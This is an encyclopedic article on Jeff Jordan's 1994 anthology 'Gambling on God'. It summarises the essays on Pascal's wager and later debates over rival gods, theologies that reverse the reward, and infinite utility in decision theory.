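# Gambling on God (1994): Jeff Jordan's collection of essays on Pascal's wager

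## Pascal's argument and the essays in the book

*Gambling on God* is a collection of nine essays on Pascal's wager, the argument that someone who cannot tell whether God exists should bet on God, because the reward for being right is so large and the loss from being wrong so small. Jeff Jordan, a philosopher at the University of Delaware, edited the book, and Rowman and Littlefield published it in May 1994. The argument takes up three or four pages of the *Pensées*, the unfinished notes of the French mathematician and philosopher Blaise Pascal (1623–1662). Several of the book's contributors defend the wager.

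In *Jordan, ed., Gambling on God*, a review for *Faith and Philosophy*, the philosopher Joshua Golding (1996) called the essays very good and the collection, as far as he knew, the first of its kind. John Ryan's essay is an abridged version of one from 1945, Ian Hacking's dates from 1972, and Richard Foley's reworks material from an earlier book. Golding judged only three of the other six to be entirely new, those by Philip Quinn, Edward McClennen and Roy Sorensen. *Pascal's Wager* (2008), a review in *Mind* of a later book by Jordan, described the anthology as "important and highly influential". The essays by George Schlesinger and Jordan deal with rival gods, and those by McClennen and Sorensen with infinite value. The other five are about the argument's history, logic, relation to evidence and morality.

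### The bet and the calculation

Anselm, Aquinas and Descartes tried to prove that God exists. Pascal instead offers a pragmatic reason for belief, one based on the benefits of believing something rather than the likelihood that it is true. To weigh benefits under uncertainty, he had to combine how good an outcome is with how probable it is, and his method is now standard in decision theory.

*Pascalian Expectations and Explorations*, by Hájek and Jackson, illustrates expected utility with a coin bet in which you receive $10 if the coin lands heads and pay $1 if it lands tails. The utility of an outcome is a number for how much it is worth to the person deciding. Here each dollar counts as one unit, however rich or poor you are. An act's expected utility is the sum, over all possible states of the world, of its utility in each state times that state's probability. For a fair coin, the expected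 utility of taking the bet is (0.5 × 10) + (0.5 × −1) = 4.5, and that of declining is 0. Under the Expectation rule, you should choose the act with the greatest expected utility, which here is taking the bet.

Pascal treats religion as a bet of the same form. Alan Hájek, who also wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager*, sets it out like this, where p is the probability that God exists and f₁, f₂ and f₃ are any finite numbers:

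| | God exists (p) | God does not exist (1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| Wager for God | ∞ | f₁ |
| Wager against God | f₂ | f₃ |

The argument has three premises. The table is correct; rationality requires you to give God's existence some positive probability; and rationality requires you to follow the Expectation rule. The calculation is then short:

Wager for God: (p × ∞) + ((1 − p) × f₁) = ∞

Wager against God: (p × f₂) + ((1 − p) × f₃) = some finite number

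Infinity times any positive number is infinity, and adding a finite term, even a heavy loss, leaves it infinite. So wagering for God has the higher expected value for every p above zero. If the prize were worth 1,000 units, cutting p from one half to one in a million would shrink its contribution to the expected value from 500 units to a thousandth of a unit. With an infinite prize, the cut makes no difference. Philosophers usually mean this infinite version when they speak of Pascal's wager. Only a person who puts the probability of God at exactly zero avoids the result, because zero times infinity counts as zero under the usual convention. That person has to compare f₁ with f₃, and the premises don't imply that f₁ is larger.

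Few people can believe something just by deciding to, so someone who accepts Pascal's argument may still not believe in God. Paul Saka, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager about God*, illustrates the difficulty with an offer of $1,000 to believe that the sky is green. But he adds that nobody gets to school merely by deciding to either; one has to wake up, dress and walk. Pascal's imagined opponent says he is made in such a way that he cannot believe, and Pascal tells him to begin as other converts did, by taking holy water and having masses said. Hájek and Jackson therefore use "wagering for God" to cover both believing in God and acting as if God exists.

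### Was the wager Pascal's own?

In the oldest essay in the book, Ryan finds forerunners of Pascal's argument in Plato's *Phaedo*, in the early Christian writers Arnobius and Lactantius, and in Thomas More. He concludes that the argument was neither original nor unique to Pascal. Golding agrees only in part. He doubts that the passages from Plato and Lactantius are pragmatic arguments. Arnobius, writing around the year 300, does give one. He argues that of two uncertain things it is more rational to believe the one that carries some hope, since an empty hope does no harm and ignoring a true one means losing salvation. But Arnobius was arguing for religious conduct and for an afterlife. In Golding's view, nobody Ryan cites used pragmatic reasons to support the belief that God exists.

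Two closer parallels have since entered the discussion. James Franklin, in *Pascal's Wager and the Origins of Decision Theory* (2018), quotes the Jesuit Antoine Sirmond, who in 1637 supposed the question of a future life to be "equally doubtful on either side" and weighed an hour of lost pleasure against an eternity of happiness. In the Latin edition of his book, Sirmond described a game in which the winner gains a penny and the loser forfeits an everlasting kingdom. In 1638 the English theologian William Chillingworth asked what man would not spend a penny on a little hope of a hundred thousand pounds, and turned next to the hope of infinite happiness.

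Neither Sirmond nor Chillingworth quite passes Golding's test, since Sirmond weighs whether there is a next life and Chillingworth urges obedience to Christ. But the test may be too narrow. Franklin reads Pascal's own conclusion as strictly about action, such as taking holy water and having masses said, and on that reading Pascal differs little from either man. Pascal's explicit decision theory is harder to find in anyone earlier, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy singles it out as distinctive.

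### Three arguments, or four

Hacking describes Pascal's text as two pieces of paper with handwriting going in all directions, full of erasures and afterthoughts. In his essay, he separates three arguments in the text and states the principle of rational choice behind each.

The first argument uses no probabilities. If God exists, those who wager for God gain everything and those who wager against get misery; if God does not exist, both are left where they were. Wagering for God can therefore never turn out worse than wagering against, and might turn out far better. The weak point is the claim that those who wager for God lose nothing if God does not exist. Saka asks what happens if the atheist is a happy hedonist or the believer a miserable puritan, and Pascal has his imagined opponent object, "I may perhaps wager too much."

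Pascal's second argument answers that objection by taking the stake into account. Suppose the chances are even and the stake is one life. If the prize is two lives, the gamble's expected value equals the stake (½ × 2 = 1), so one might play. If the prize is three lives, the expected value is one and a half, and a person who has to play anyway would be foolish to refuse. Eternal life is worth incomparably more than three lives. Hacking called the assumption of even chances "a monstrous premiss". The third argument, the infinite wager, drops that assumption and works with any positive probability.

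McClennen counts four arguments in Pascal's passage. *Pascal's wager revisited* (Jordan, 1998) explains that the extra one addresses a person in radical uncertainty, who gives the alternatives equal probabilities and then works out the expected utilities. The second argument also uses a probability of one half, but for a person who has weighed the evidence and found it roughly equal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds a different fourth argument near the end of the passage, where Pascal promises that the convert will become faithful, humble, generous and truthful, and so will gain in this life too. If he were right, the convert would be risking nothing, and the choice would not be a gamble.

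Golding thinks that Hacking, like many others, has mistaken the purpose of the third argument. On Golding's reading, Pascal turns to questions of value only because he takes the evidence for and against God to be evenly balanced. He brings in the infinite reward to answer the worry about wagering too much, never to answer the objection that God is improbable. This seems right about the order of Pascal's thoughts, but Pascal also writes of "a chance of gain against a finite number of chances of loss", which plainly covers odds much worse than even. Golding's complaint is therefore an objection to Hacking's account of what Pascal was trying to do, but it doesn't refute the infinite wager, which someone who thinks God unlikely still has to answer.

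### Evidence and benefit

Foley's essay matters most for that sort of person. He attributes to Pascal the view that pragmatic reasons ordinarily should not decide what we believe, but may when the possible gain or loss is very large. In Golding's summary, Foley defends this view by denying that evidence and benefit are as separate as they look. Foley holds that we prefer simple scientific theories to complicated ones for pragmatic reasons, so practical considerations already affect how we assess evidence. Golding sees something close to a contradiction, because if all assessment of evidence rests on practical considerations, it is unclear what Foley conceded when he said that they are sometimes out of place.

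Foley could reply that usefulness might settle the general standards by which people weigh evidence without affecting most particular judgments, just as a league may choose its offside rule to make football enjoyable but forbid referees to consider enjoyment when applying it. The wager, however, requires benefit to count in one particular judgment, and the example of simple theories does little to support that. Jordan presents the pragmatic case more clearly, without treating a large reward as a kind of evidence. He says that a proposition may lack the evidence that would make it rational to believe, yet it may still be rational to bring oneself to believe it.

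Thomas Morris, by contrast, bases the wager's probability on evidence. He is sympathetic to giving God's existence a probability of one half. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he imagines a person who has evidence on both sides and finds it equal. This is safer than arguing from ignorance, which does not by itself justify even odds. Otherwise, a lottery ticket holder could put her chances at one half because she will either win or not win.

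Morris also treats the wager as one step in a longer process. Pascal thought that the evidence for Christianity would become acceptable to those who had made a leap of faith, and the wager helps a person to make the leap. Golding is not persuaded that belief has to come first. Hoping that God exists, and being friendly to the possibility, might be enough to let someone see whatever evidence there is. At best, he says, Morris has defended a variant of Pascal's argument, on which we have good pragmatic reason to try to gain belief. But this variant is at least close to Pascal's advice to his opponent, which is to try to gain belief by taking holy water and having masses said.

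### Three moral charges

Quinn's essay answers three objections that following the wager would be wrong even if it is rational. One is that the wager encourages intellectual docility. Pascal lends this some support by admitting that the religious routine will dull the convert's sharpness (*vous abêtira*, literally "will make you a beast"). Quinn replies that when the evidence is equally balanced, belief in God is rationally permissible, and the wager only uses practical considerations to choose between two permissible beliefs. Golding objects that equal evidence seems to make agnosticism the only permissible attitude, but says Quinn could reject this by adding Pascal's claim that the choice is forced and agnosticism is not a real option.

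The next charge comes from the Victorian mathematician W. K. Clifford, who held that it is always wrong to believe anything on insufficient evidence, because the habit spreads credulity and harms society. Quinn doesn't dispute the rule, but he suggests that how much evidence is sufficient depends on what is at stake. This has some force, since someone about to eat a wild mushroom should want better evidence that it is safe than someone about to photograph it. Golding answers on Clifford's behalf that the stakes should affect what we do, not what we believe. One can decline to eat the mushroom without believing that it is poisonous. Quinn's reply therefore conflicts with Clifford's rule more than Quinn acknowledges, and Golding would again fall back on the forced choice.

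Quinn does better against the complaint about complicity. The philosopher Terence Penelhum argued in 1971 that it is immoral for God to deny eternal happiness to honest unbelievers, and that anyone who takes the wager is complicit. Quinn replies that God owes nobody infinite bliss, so giving believers more than they deserve is not immoral as long as unbelievers are treated justly. Golding finds this reply adequate, but it covers only a God who treats unbelievers justly, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Pascal's argument leaves that open. The calculation still works if f₂ stands for an extremely unjust punishment, provided the punishment is finite.

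### Two gaps

Pascal's argument depends heavily on the claim that everyone must wager, and Golding complains that none of the nine essays examines it. Pascal simply asserts it: "you must wager. It is not optional." The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reads the wager in a way that makes this true almost by definition. To wager for God is to take up a way of life that fosters belief, and anyone who doesn't, including the undecided, wagers against. The decision table needs only two rows that together cover every option, and this reading supplies them.

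Golding's defence does not answer Clifford. Clifford could agree that everyone either takes up the religious life or does not, and add that those who do not can suspend judgement, so nobody has to believe anything on insufficient evidence. The defence would work only if everyone had to believe either that God exists or that God does not, and plenty of people believe neither.

The second gap is the lack of a reason why belief in God should be necessary for infinite bliss, or even make it more likely. Golding says that the contributors touch on this without treating it adequately, although the table depends on it, with ∞ in the top row and a finite f₂ below. The point was already disputed in Pascal's Paris. Franklin explains that Jesuits such as Sirmond thought good works done with a good intention might be enough for salvation. Pascal, who belonged to the stricter Jansenist party, ridiculed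 them. If there is any positive probability that the Jesuits were right, a person who wagers against God also has some chance of an infinite reward. Then f₂ is no longer finite, and the calculation gives infinity in both rows.

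## Rival gods and rival theologies

Gods other than the Jesuits' kind could also put an infinite reward in the bottom row of Pascal's table. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes the French philosopher Denis Diderot, who remarked in 1746 that "an Imam could reason just as well this way." The imam could replace Pascal's God with Allah and conclude by the same calculation that everyone should become a Muslim. Philosophers call this the many-gods objection. The wager does not single out Pascal's God, because other possible gods offer the same infinite reward.

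Jordan breaks the objection into premises. There are innumerable logically possible gods. Each has some positive probability of existing and giving its devotees an infinite reward. Wagering for any one of them therefore has infinite expected utility by Pascal's arithmetic, so the Expectation rule gives no reason to prefer one to another.

The first premise is easy to defend because gods are easy to invent. James Cargile pointed out in 1966 that for every real number there is a possible god who likes contemplating that number more than doing anything else. Lawrence Pasternack's *The Many Gods Objection to Pascal's Wager* (2012) collects other examples, including a god who requires people to step on every third crack in the pavement and one who rewards only those who prefer Chardonnay to all other wines. J. L. Mackie's candidates are harder to dismiss. He suggested that the one church that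 offers salvation might be that of the Anabaptists, the Mormons, the Sunnis or the worshippers of Kali.

Craig Duncan (2018), in *The Many-Gods Objection to Pascal's Wager*, sets out a table with three rival gods, each of whom saves only one group:

| | God who saves only Christians | God who saves only Muslims | God who saves only non-believers | No god |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose Christianity | ∞ | finite | finite | finite |
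| Choose Islam | finite | ∞ | finite | finite |
| Choose neither | finite | finite | ∞ | finite |

Suppose the first god has a probability of 2%, the second 1% and the third one in a billion. If salvation were worth a billion units, the three bets would be worth 20 million units, 10 million units and one unit, and Christianity would be the best bet. With an infinite prize, all three bets have infinite expected value. Non-believers only have to give the god who favours them a probability above zero, which is all that Pascal asked of them for his own. They don't have to believe in that god, which would make them theists.

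### Choosing the most probable prize

In the book, Schlesinger accepts that the expectations are equal and adds a rule for breaking the tie. When they are all infinite, he writes, "the criterion for choosing the outcome to bet on is its probability." Pascal has no such rule, but it is hard to do without one. Elizabeth Jackson, in *Pascal's Wager for Christianity*, imagines a die and two buttons. The red button gives you an infinite good unless the die lands on six, and the green button gives it to you only if it does. The Expectation rule counts the buttons as equal, so it implies that you should press the green one if someone paid you a dollar to do so, which is plainly wrong.

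Schlesinger then appeals to simplicity to argue that the traditional God is more probable than the others. He and William Lycan had argued in 1989 that when many scientific theories fit the data equally well, we prefer the simplest. "Absolutely perfect" is a simple description, and they held that it implies all of God's other traditional attributes. A god who cares about Chardonnay raises further questions, such as why he cares about that wine, and the answers would make the hypothesis more complicated and so less probable.

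This is a good answer to Cargile and to the invented gods, but Golding thinks Schlesinger has overlooked the most worrying rival, a god who grants infinite bliss to everyone. Schlesinger has not shown that this god is less simple or less probable than one who saves only the devout. Quinn's answer to the charge of complicity makes this problem worse. If God owes nobody infinite bliss, whatever they do, desert cannot explain why God should give it only to believers.

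Golding's counterexample defeats the wager under the Expectation rule alone, because it gives both belief and non-belief an infinite expected value. It does less harm to Schlesinger's rule, provided that rule ranks acts by their total chance of an infinite reward. Suppose the all-accepting god has a probability of 5% and a god who saves only believers has a probability of 2%. The believer then has a 7% chance of bliss and the non-believer 5%. Duncan gives the theist this reply, which is why his table includes a god who saves only non-believers. Under Schlesinger's rule, non-belief is at least as good a bet as belief only if that god is at least as probable as the one who saves only believers.

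Golding has another doubt, which the tie-breaker does not remove. If the Expectation rule gives absurd results when comparing two infinite prizes, it is less clear why anyone should trust it to compare an infinite prize with a finite one.

### A wager for some god or other

Jordan's essay in the book does not use Schlesinger's rule, though he had used it in a 1991 paper. He separates three forms of the many-gods objection. Golding treats the first two as the same challenge, which is that the wager cannot settle which god to believe in because there are infinitely many possible gods. Jordan replies that something can be possible without having any probability, so belief in merely possible gods has no expected value and Pascal was entitled to ignore them.

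Jordan's third form of the objection involves gods who do have some probability, such as those of Judaism and Islam. He concedes that this form partly succeeds, because the wager gives no reason to prefer one of these gods to another. He falls back on what he calls an "ecumenical" wager, on which one should at least be some sort of theist rather than an atheist or agnostic.

The all-accepting god is a much bigger problem here, because without a tie-breaker the ecumenical wager works only if atheists and agnostics have no chance at all of infinite bliss. Jordan says in a note that most people, if not all, see no reason to think atheists and agnostics have such a chance. Golding calls this false, and he seems right. Many people who think a perfectly good and forgiving God might exist would also think that God might forgive an honest atheist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that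 the source of infinite reward need not even be a god, and could be a supreme pleasure machine that works for everyone, whatever they believe.

Jordan appeals to tradition to decide which possibilities have no probability. Outlandish gods have "no backing of tradition," whereas generations of inquirers have examined the established religions. According to Pasternack, Jordan compares the outlandish gods to the possibility that a tossed coin will stay in mid-air, which people properly ignore when betting on heads or tails. But people can ignore that possibility because little depends on it. If someone offered an infinite prize for a coin that stayed in mid-air, by Pascal's reasoning a bettor should care about the difference between a tiny chance and none. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Saka cites Sorensen's essay for the similar point that it seems irrational to dismiss an unlikely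 possibility when the stakes are high enough.

Pasternack also doubts that long examination is worth much. Aquinas and Newton may have been equally clever, but Newton knew about inertia, which undermines Aquinas's argument that moving things require a first mover. Traditions also held for centuries that demons spread disease. Pasternack's criticism shows only that age is weak evidence for a doctrine, and a religion with witnesses and scriptures might still be more probable than one that a philosopher made up. That is enough for Schlesinger, who needs only a difference in probability, but not for Jordan, who needs the invented religion to have a probability of exactly zero.

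Saka (2001), in *Pascal's Wager and the Many Gods Objection*, attacks both Jordan's limit to traditional religions and Schlesinger's appeal to simplicity. His best counterexample, which accepts Jordan's limit, is a form of Buddhism in which a person attains nirvana only by clearing the mind of thoughts and desires, including the belief that God exists. Buddhism has strong backing from tradition, so even a decision table containing only traditional religions need not favour theism.

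Another defence limits the decision table to the options Pascal's readers took seriously. Franklin says that for men of the world in Paris in 1660, only Catholicism and atheism had any real probability. Saka replies that they knew of Judaism, Islam, several kinds of Protestantism and the paganism of Greece, Rome and the New World. Samuel Lebens, in *Pascal, Pascalberg, and friends* (2020), argues instead that some people are blameless, or even praiseworthy, for ignoring all religions but one. His argument supports Jewish and Muslim versions of the wager as well as a Christian one, which comes close to agreeing with Diderot about the imam.

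Morris and Quinn also say that the wager is for people to whom only Christianity and modern atheism are live options, meaning views they could seriously adopt. Golding answers that this confuses what a person could believe with what might be true. An atheist may be unable to believe in a god who rewards atheists, but he doesn't need to believe in that god to receive the reward.

### Mougin and Sober's bet against Pascal

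Gregory Mougin and Elliott Sober's *Betting against Pascal's Wager* appeared in *Noûs* in 1994, the same year as Jordan's collection. Mougin and Sober think only one of the traditional objections succeeds, that Pascal assumes a particular theology (an account of who receives what after death) without justifying it. In Pascal's theology God rewards theists, whereas in the reversed theology atheists are rewarded and theists punished. They add two objections of their own, which they say go deeper because they work even if Pascal's theology is probable.

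One objection is that the wager is fragile, meaning that a slight change in a background assumption changes the result. Someone certain of Pascal's theology should bet on God. But if she gives any probability at all to the reversed theology, in which God rewards atheists, atheism also offers a chance of an infinite reward, and the two bets have equal expected value.

Making the prize finite does not necessarily help. Let the reward be the same enormous finite amount under both theologies. Suppose Pascal's theology has a probability of 0.9 and the reversed theology 0.1, and suppose God has a probability of 0.01, independent of which theology is true. A theist collects Pascal's reward only if God exists and Pascal's theology is true:

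0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009

Under the reversed theology, atheists receive the reward whether or not God exists, so an atheist's chance of it is the full 0.1. If the reward is worth a million units, theism has an expected value of 9,000 units and atheism 100,000, even though the bettor thinks Pascal's theology nine times as likely as its reverse. Punishments of equal size would not change the order. Theism is the better bet only if the probability that God exists and Pascal's theology is true exceeds the probability of the reversed theology.

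The result depends on taking seriously an afterlife that rewards atheists without a god. If the reversed theology also needed God, the atheist's chance of reward would fall to 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001, and theism would be the better bet. But a person who thinks God very unlikely can't easily reject the reversed theology for being unlikely too. If God's probability is 1% and these are the only two theologies considered, atheism is the better bet once the reversed theology's probability exceeds about 1%.

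Mougin and Sober's other objection concerns someone who believes that there is no God but accepts Pascal's theology. According to the wager, this combination has poor prospects. She can improve them either by coming to believe in God or by keeping her atheism and adopting the reversed theology, on which atheists do well. If benefit is a good enough reason to change her mind about God, it should also be a good enough reason to change her mind about theology, and the wager gives her no basis for choosing between the two.

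Jordan answered both objections in 1998. Against fragility, he argued that infinite utilities would undermine every decision. If opening an umbrella and being caught without one each carry a remote chance of infinite loss, both choices have an expected utility of minus infinity. Small changes in probability make no difference, so fragility can't distinguish good decisions from bad ones. This is a strange defence of the infinite wager, because it implies that anyone who admits infinite utilities may be unable to make even everyday decisions.

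His other answer is to give "cooked-up" theologies a probability of zero. He rejects the principle that every possible proposition must have a positive probability. It is logically possible that Jones had no parents, he says, but Jones can reasonably give this a probability of zero. He admits that such assignments expose a person to a Dutch book, a set of bets that look fair but guarantee a loss, though he thinks only a nearly omniscient bookmaker could exploit this. But strict atheists can use the same freedom to give Pascal's God a probability of zero. Duncan also points out that anyone with even slight evidence for a hypothesis should give it some probability, and cannot just declare that it is not a live option.

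In the finite case, Jordan replies that the wager still works for people who think God about as likely as not. If God's probability is 0.5 and the other numbers stay the same, theism gives a 0.45 chance of the reward, well above 0.1. He adds that a being who rewarded and punished against our ordinary sense of fairness would be too untrustworthy for its promises to have much value. But many people would say the same of a God who punishes honest unbelief. Jordan came to recommend only a finite wager, and he accepts that it will not persuade those who think God very improbable, who are the people in Mougin and Sober's example.

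A person could change their theology instead of their mind about God. Jordan responds that no argument can be expected to move everyone, but when two changes of belief promise about the same benefit, it is prudent to choose the one that disturbs fewer of our other beliefs. He says theism is a live hypothesis for many people, whereas Druidism and the reversed theology are not. This is reasonable advice for a hesitant agnostic brought up in a church, but for a settled atheist, becoming a theist may disturb as many beliefs as adopting an odd view of the afterlife. Jordan says that how many people are in each position is an empirical matter.

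### Ranking the gods

Later defenders have mostly followed Schlesinger in choosing by probability, and several have tried to build his rule into the mathematics. *Surreal Decisions* (2021) uses surreal numbers, in which half of an infinite quantity is smaller than the whole. One of its examples includes Zeus, who rewards only his own followers and damns everyone else, and Athena, who gives everyone infinite utility. The method can rank a bettor's options even when the decision table includes both gods.

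In a 2012 paper, Paul Bartha lets the probabilities of rival gods change. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he treats the wager as a sequence of decisions. After each round, a god's probability rises or falls according to how good a bet that god seemed, and Bartha accepts only probabilities that have reached an equilibrium. In a simplified case, two jealous gods offer equal rewards, and one starts with a probability of 0.6 and the other with 0.4. Multiplying each probability by the expected value of betting on that god, then rescaling the results to add up to 1, raises the first god's probability to about 0.69. A second round raises it to about 0.84, and further rounds bring it closer to 1.

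This fits Pascal's advice that religious practice will gradually produce belief. But in the simplified case, someone who started with the probabilities reversed would become just as certain of the other god, though neither person would have learned anything new. In a 2018 chapter, Bartha extends the approach to more complex versions of the many-gods objection and argues that it answers some of them but raises new challenges.

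Pasternack tries to remove gods from the table without relying on tradition. A trickster such as the Norse god Loki might reward one devotee and refuse another on a whim, so there is no value to write in the cell. Pasternack would therefore leave him out, and an atheist can accept this as readily as a theist. However, this reasoning does not exclude a god who reliably saves non-believers.

Duncan argues that this god is enough to defeat the wager once probabilities count. He replaces infinity with H, a finite number as large as one likes. Let *c* be the probability of the god who saves only Christians and *s* that of the god who saves only non-believers. Christianity then has a higher expected utility than non-belief exactly when

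*c* − *s* > *f* / H

where *f* collects all the worldly gains and losses. Since H is enormous, the right-hand side is almost zero, and Christianity wins in practice whenever *c* is greater than *s*. A non-believer can't get by with just any positive value of *s*, so Duncan rejects the ambitious form of the many-gods objection. His more modest form says that nobody is in a position to judge which of the two probabilities is greater.

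Duncan first argues that both gods are very unlikely, because a perfectly good god would not exclude people from salvation for morally innocent beliefs. Quinn replies that salvation is an undeserved gift, but Duncan answers that a teacher who owes her pupils no Halloween sweets still does wrong if she gives them to everyone except the child with red hair. He thinks scripture is evidence for the god who saves Christians, but extremely weak evidence. In favour of the god who saves non-believers, he notes that the wager is meant for people who lack sufficient evidence for belief, so this god would at least be rewarding non-believers for respecting the evidence. Duncan thinks we cannot weigh these considerations precisely enough to say which god is more likely.

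Jackson makes the opposite judgement. She assumes it is more likely that at least one traditional religion is true than that atheists go to heaven and theists do not. If so, everyone should practise the religion they find most probable among those that offer infinite goods, even if they think it very unlikely. She suspects that many Western atheists would already put Christianity first.

Her assumption is plausible for someone who gives the testimony of religious traditions some weight, and Duncan does not examine that testimony in detail. He lists reasons to distrust the New Testament, such as inconsistencies between the Gospels and the decades that passed before anyone wrote them down, and asks readers who disagree to accept his assessment for the sake of argument. But on his own formula, a reader who disagrees only slightly could find that Christian belief has incomparably more expected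 utility than non-belief. He says this would be the case if *c* were 0.00002 and *s* were 0.00001.

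## Whether decision theory can handle infinite value

Golding doubts that a rule that cannot rank two infinite prizes is fit to compare an infinite prize with a finite one. He says McClennen's essay strengthens this doubt by examining why anyone should follow the Expectation rule.

The usual justification for ranking gambles by expected utility is a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. According to the theorem, if a person's preferences among gambles obey a few axioms, we can assign numbers to outcomes so that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. The numbers come from those preferences. Suppose you prefer a holiday to a concert and a concert to staying at home, and would be just as happy with the concert as with a 30% chance of the holiday and a 70% chance of staying at home. If the holiday has a utility of 1 and staying at home has a utility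 of 0, the concert has a utility of 0.3.

McClennen objects that these axioms exclude infinite utility, so Pascal cannot keep his infinite prize without losing the justification for his rule. Bartha (2007) sets out the objection in detail in *Taking Stock of Infinite Value*.

### Where the axioms fail

Jordan credits McClennen with the argument from the Monotonicity axiom. According to this axiom, when two gambles have the same prizes, one must prefer the gamble with the higher chance of the better prize. Suppose that one gamble gives you a 0.9 chance of salvation and another a 0.1 chance, and that you get nothing if you lose:

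0.9 × ∞ = ∞

0.1 × ∞ = ∞

Under the Expectation rule you should be indifferent between them, but under the axiom you must prefer the first. Nobody can obey both.

The Continuity axiom fails too. It implies that if one outcome ranks between two others, some gamble between those two is exactly as good as the middle one. If the outcomes are a million dollars, one dollar and nothing, and each dollar is worth one unit, a one-in-a-million chance of the million is exactly as good as the dollar. If salvation replaces the million dollars, any positive chance of it has infinite expected utility and a zero chance has none, so no gamble is worth exactly one unit. Bartha gives the example with utilities of infinity, 1 and 0. Herzberg (2011), in *Hyperreal Expected Utilities and Pascal’s Wager*, attributes the conflict with continuity to McClennen as well, whereas Jordan mentions only monotonicity.

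*Surreal Decisions* also compares two coin-toss games. Heads brings infinite utility in both, but tails wins you 10,000 units in the first and loses you 10,000 in the second. Everyone would choose the first game, yet the two games have the same expected utility. If tails brings infinite misery instead, the expected utility is ∞ − ∞, which is undefined, even if the coin favours heads by nine to one.

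Pascal could give up continuity fairly easily. Someone who refuses to trade even the smallest chance of salvation for a dollar is not obviously confused, and Pascal thinks everyone should have that attitude. Monotonicity is much harder to give up, because nobody would be indifferent between a 0.9 chance of salvation and a 0.1 chance. But without continuity the theorem no longer applies, and Pascal needs another reason to follow the Expectation rule.

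Jordan points out that the law of large numbers can't justify the rule in Pascal's case. A casino that plays the same game a million times can expect its average takings per game to be close to the game's expected value, but the wager is a single bet and has no average. He allows that a Pascalian could reply that every set of axioms is controversial, and he cites a book by McClennen himself that criticises the standard ones. Still, he thinks justifying the rule without them would be a formidable task. Golding agrees that the rule needs some framework behind it but isn't sure that it has to be the standard one.

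### Sorensen's plea for infinite value

Sorensen draws the opposite conclusion. According to Golding, he urges decision theorists to make room for infinite value but is not sure how they should do it. If decision theory and infinite value conflict, Sorensen would change the theory.

Two thought experiments in *Salvaging Pascal's Wager*, by Jackson and Rogers, support him. In one, you choose between a heaven that repeats a decent meal forever and one that repeats the best day of your life forever. In the other, as with Jackson's die and two buttons, you choose between better and worse odds of the same infinite good. Both choices are easy. A theory that cannot represent such clear preferences seems incomplete, which is a reason to extend it before concluding that infinite value makes no sense.

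Sorensen was not offering Pascal an easy rescue, however. Hájek (2003), in *Waging War on Pascal's Wager*, cites his essay, along with a 1984 paper by Paul Weirich, for the point that expected utility may be a poor guide when a gamble's variance is large, particularly if the gamble happens only once. Variance measures how widely the possible results spread around their average. For a chance *p* of winning *N* units and otherwise nothing, it is

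*p* × (1 − *p*) × *N*²

A coin toss for 100 units has a variance of 2,500, and a coin toss for 1,000 units has a variance of 250,000. With an infinite prize the variance is infinite, which is a fair reason to doubt that expected utility alone should settle the wager. But infinite variance can't be enough to make a bet unwise, because the variance is also infinite when the chance of salvation is 0.999999, and nobody would turn down that gamble because of its variance.

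Hájek also lists Sorensen as dissenting from Schlesinger's rule of choosing the most probable infinite prize. Bartha, following Sorensen and McClennen, objects that the rule looks ad hoc when Schlesinger extends it to infinite prizes. For finite prizes, it is the Monotonicity axiom, which belongs to a system in which the Expectation rule also holds, but Schlesinger has no such system for infinite ones. This objection shows that he lacks a theory from which the rule follows, not that the rule is false, and Jackson's two buttons suggest that it is true.

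### Leaving it to a coin

The need for such a theory became more pressing because of an objection that the philosopher Antony Duff published in 1986 and Hájek later developed. Richard Jeffrey had made a similar point in 1983. It involves no rival gods. Suppose you toss a coin, wager for God if it lands heads and wager against God if it lands tails. This is a mixed strategy, which leaves the choice between two acts to a chance device. Its expected utility is

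(½ × ∞) + (½ × a finite number) = ∞

That is as good as wagering for God outright. You could instead buy one ticket in a million-ticket lottery and wager for God only if it wins:

(1/1,000,000 × ∞) + (999,999/1,000,000 × a finite number) = ∞

If the probability that God exists is 1%, wagering outright gives you a 1% chance of salvation. Wagering only if you win a coin toss gives you a 0.5% chance, and wagering only if your lottery ticket wins gives you a chance of one in a hundred million. The Expectation rule does not distinguish between these options.

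Hájek argues that a person whose coin lands tails still has infinite expected utility, whatever they do next, because they might yet become a believer. He is answering the objection that such a person should go through Pascal's argument again and wager for God after all. The same is true of everyone else, since a person who goes for a beer instead of thinking about the wager has some chance of wagering for God anyway. Hájek says this holds even for someone who practises devil worship. Every action then has infinite expected utility. Duff concluded that he had no reason to try to make himself more likely to believe.

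Hájek's general claim depends on giving every such possibility a positive probability, which Jordan would refuse to do. But refusing does not help against the coin, since nobody doubts that a fair coin can land heads. Hájek therefore calls the wager invalid, meaning that its conclusion would not follow even if all its premises were true. Many earlier critics attacked the premises but accepted the logic, and he says Hacking, in Jordan's collection, did so most emphatically.

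Schlesinger replies to Duff by again applying his rule, which favours wagering outright over tossing a coin. He adds that the afterlife may have further good qualities available only to people who pursued belief, not to those who came to it by luck. Golding objects that if finite extras in heaven count, so do the finite pleasures that a religious person gives up on earth, which brings back the worry about wagering too much.

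Schlesinger's first answer is much better. Hájek finds the rule plausible at first sight and accepts that it excludes the coin and the lottery ticket. He replies only that Pascal never used it, so the argument in the *Pensées* is still invalid. That matters to a historian, but someone deciding whether to go to mass can add the rule as a premise.

### Hájek's dilemma

Hájek tries to do without the extra rule by changing the value of salvation. One of his four proposals uses the mathematician John Conway's surreal numbers, which include a number ω larger than every ordinary number. If salvation is worth ω and the probability that God exists is 1%, wagering outright is worth about 0.01ω and tossing the coin half that. Both are infinitely better than any earthly prize, but wagering outright is better than tossing the coin.

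If salvation is worth ω, an infinite number that shrinks when multiplied by a probability below one, then something could be better than salvation, because ω + 1 is larger than ω. A reward of ω² would be as far above salvation as salvation is above a dollar. This conflicts with Pascal, who wrote that "unity joined to infinity adds nothing to it" and promised the winner everything. Hájek presents this as a dilemma. With the ordinary infinity, nothing can be better than salvation, but half a chance of it is as good as certainty. Using ω avoids that problem but means salvation is no longer the best possible reward.

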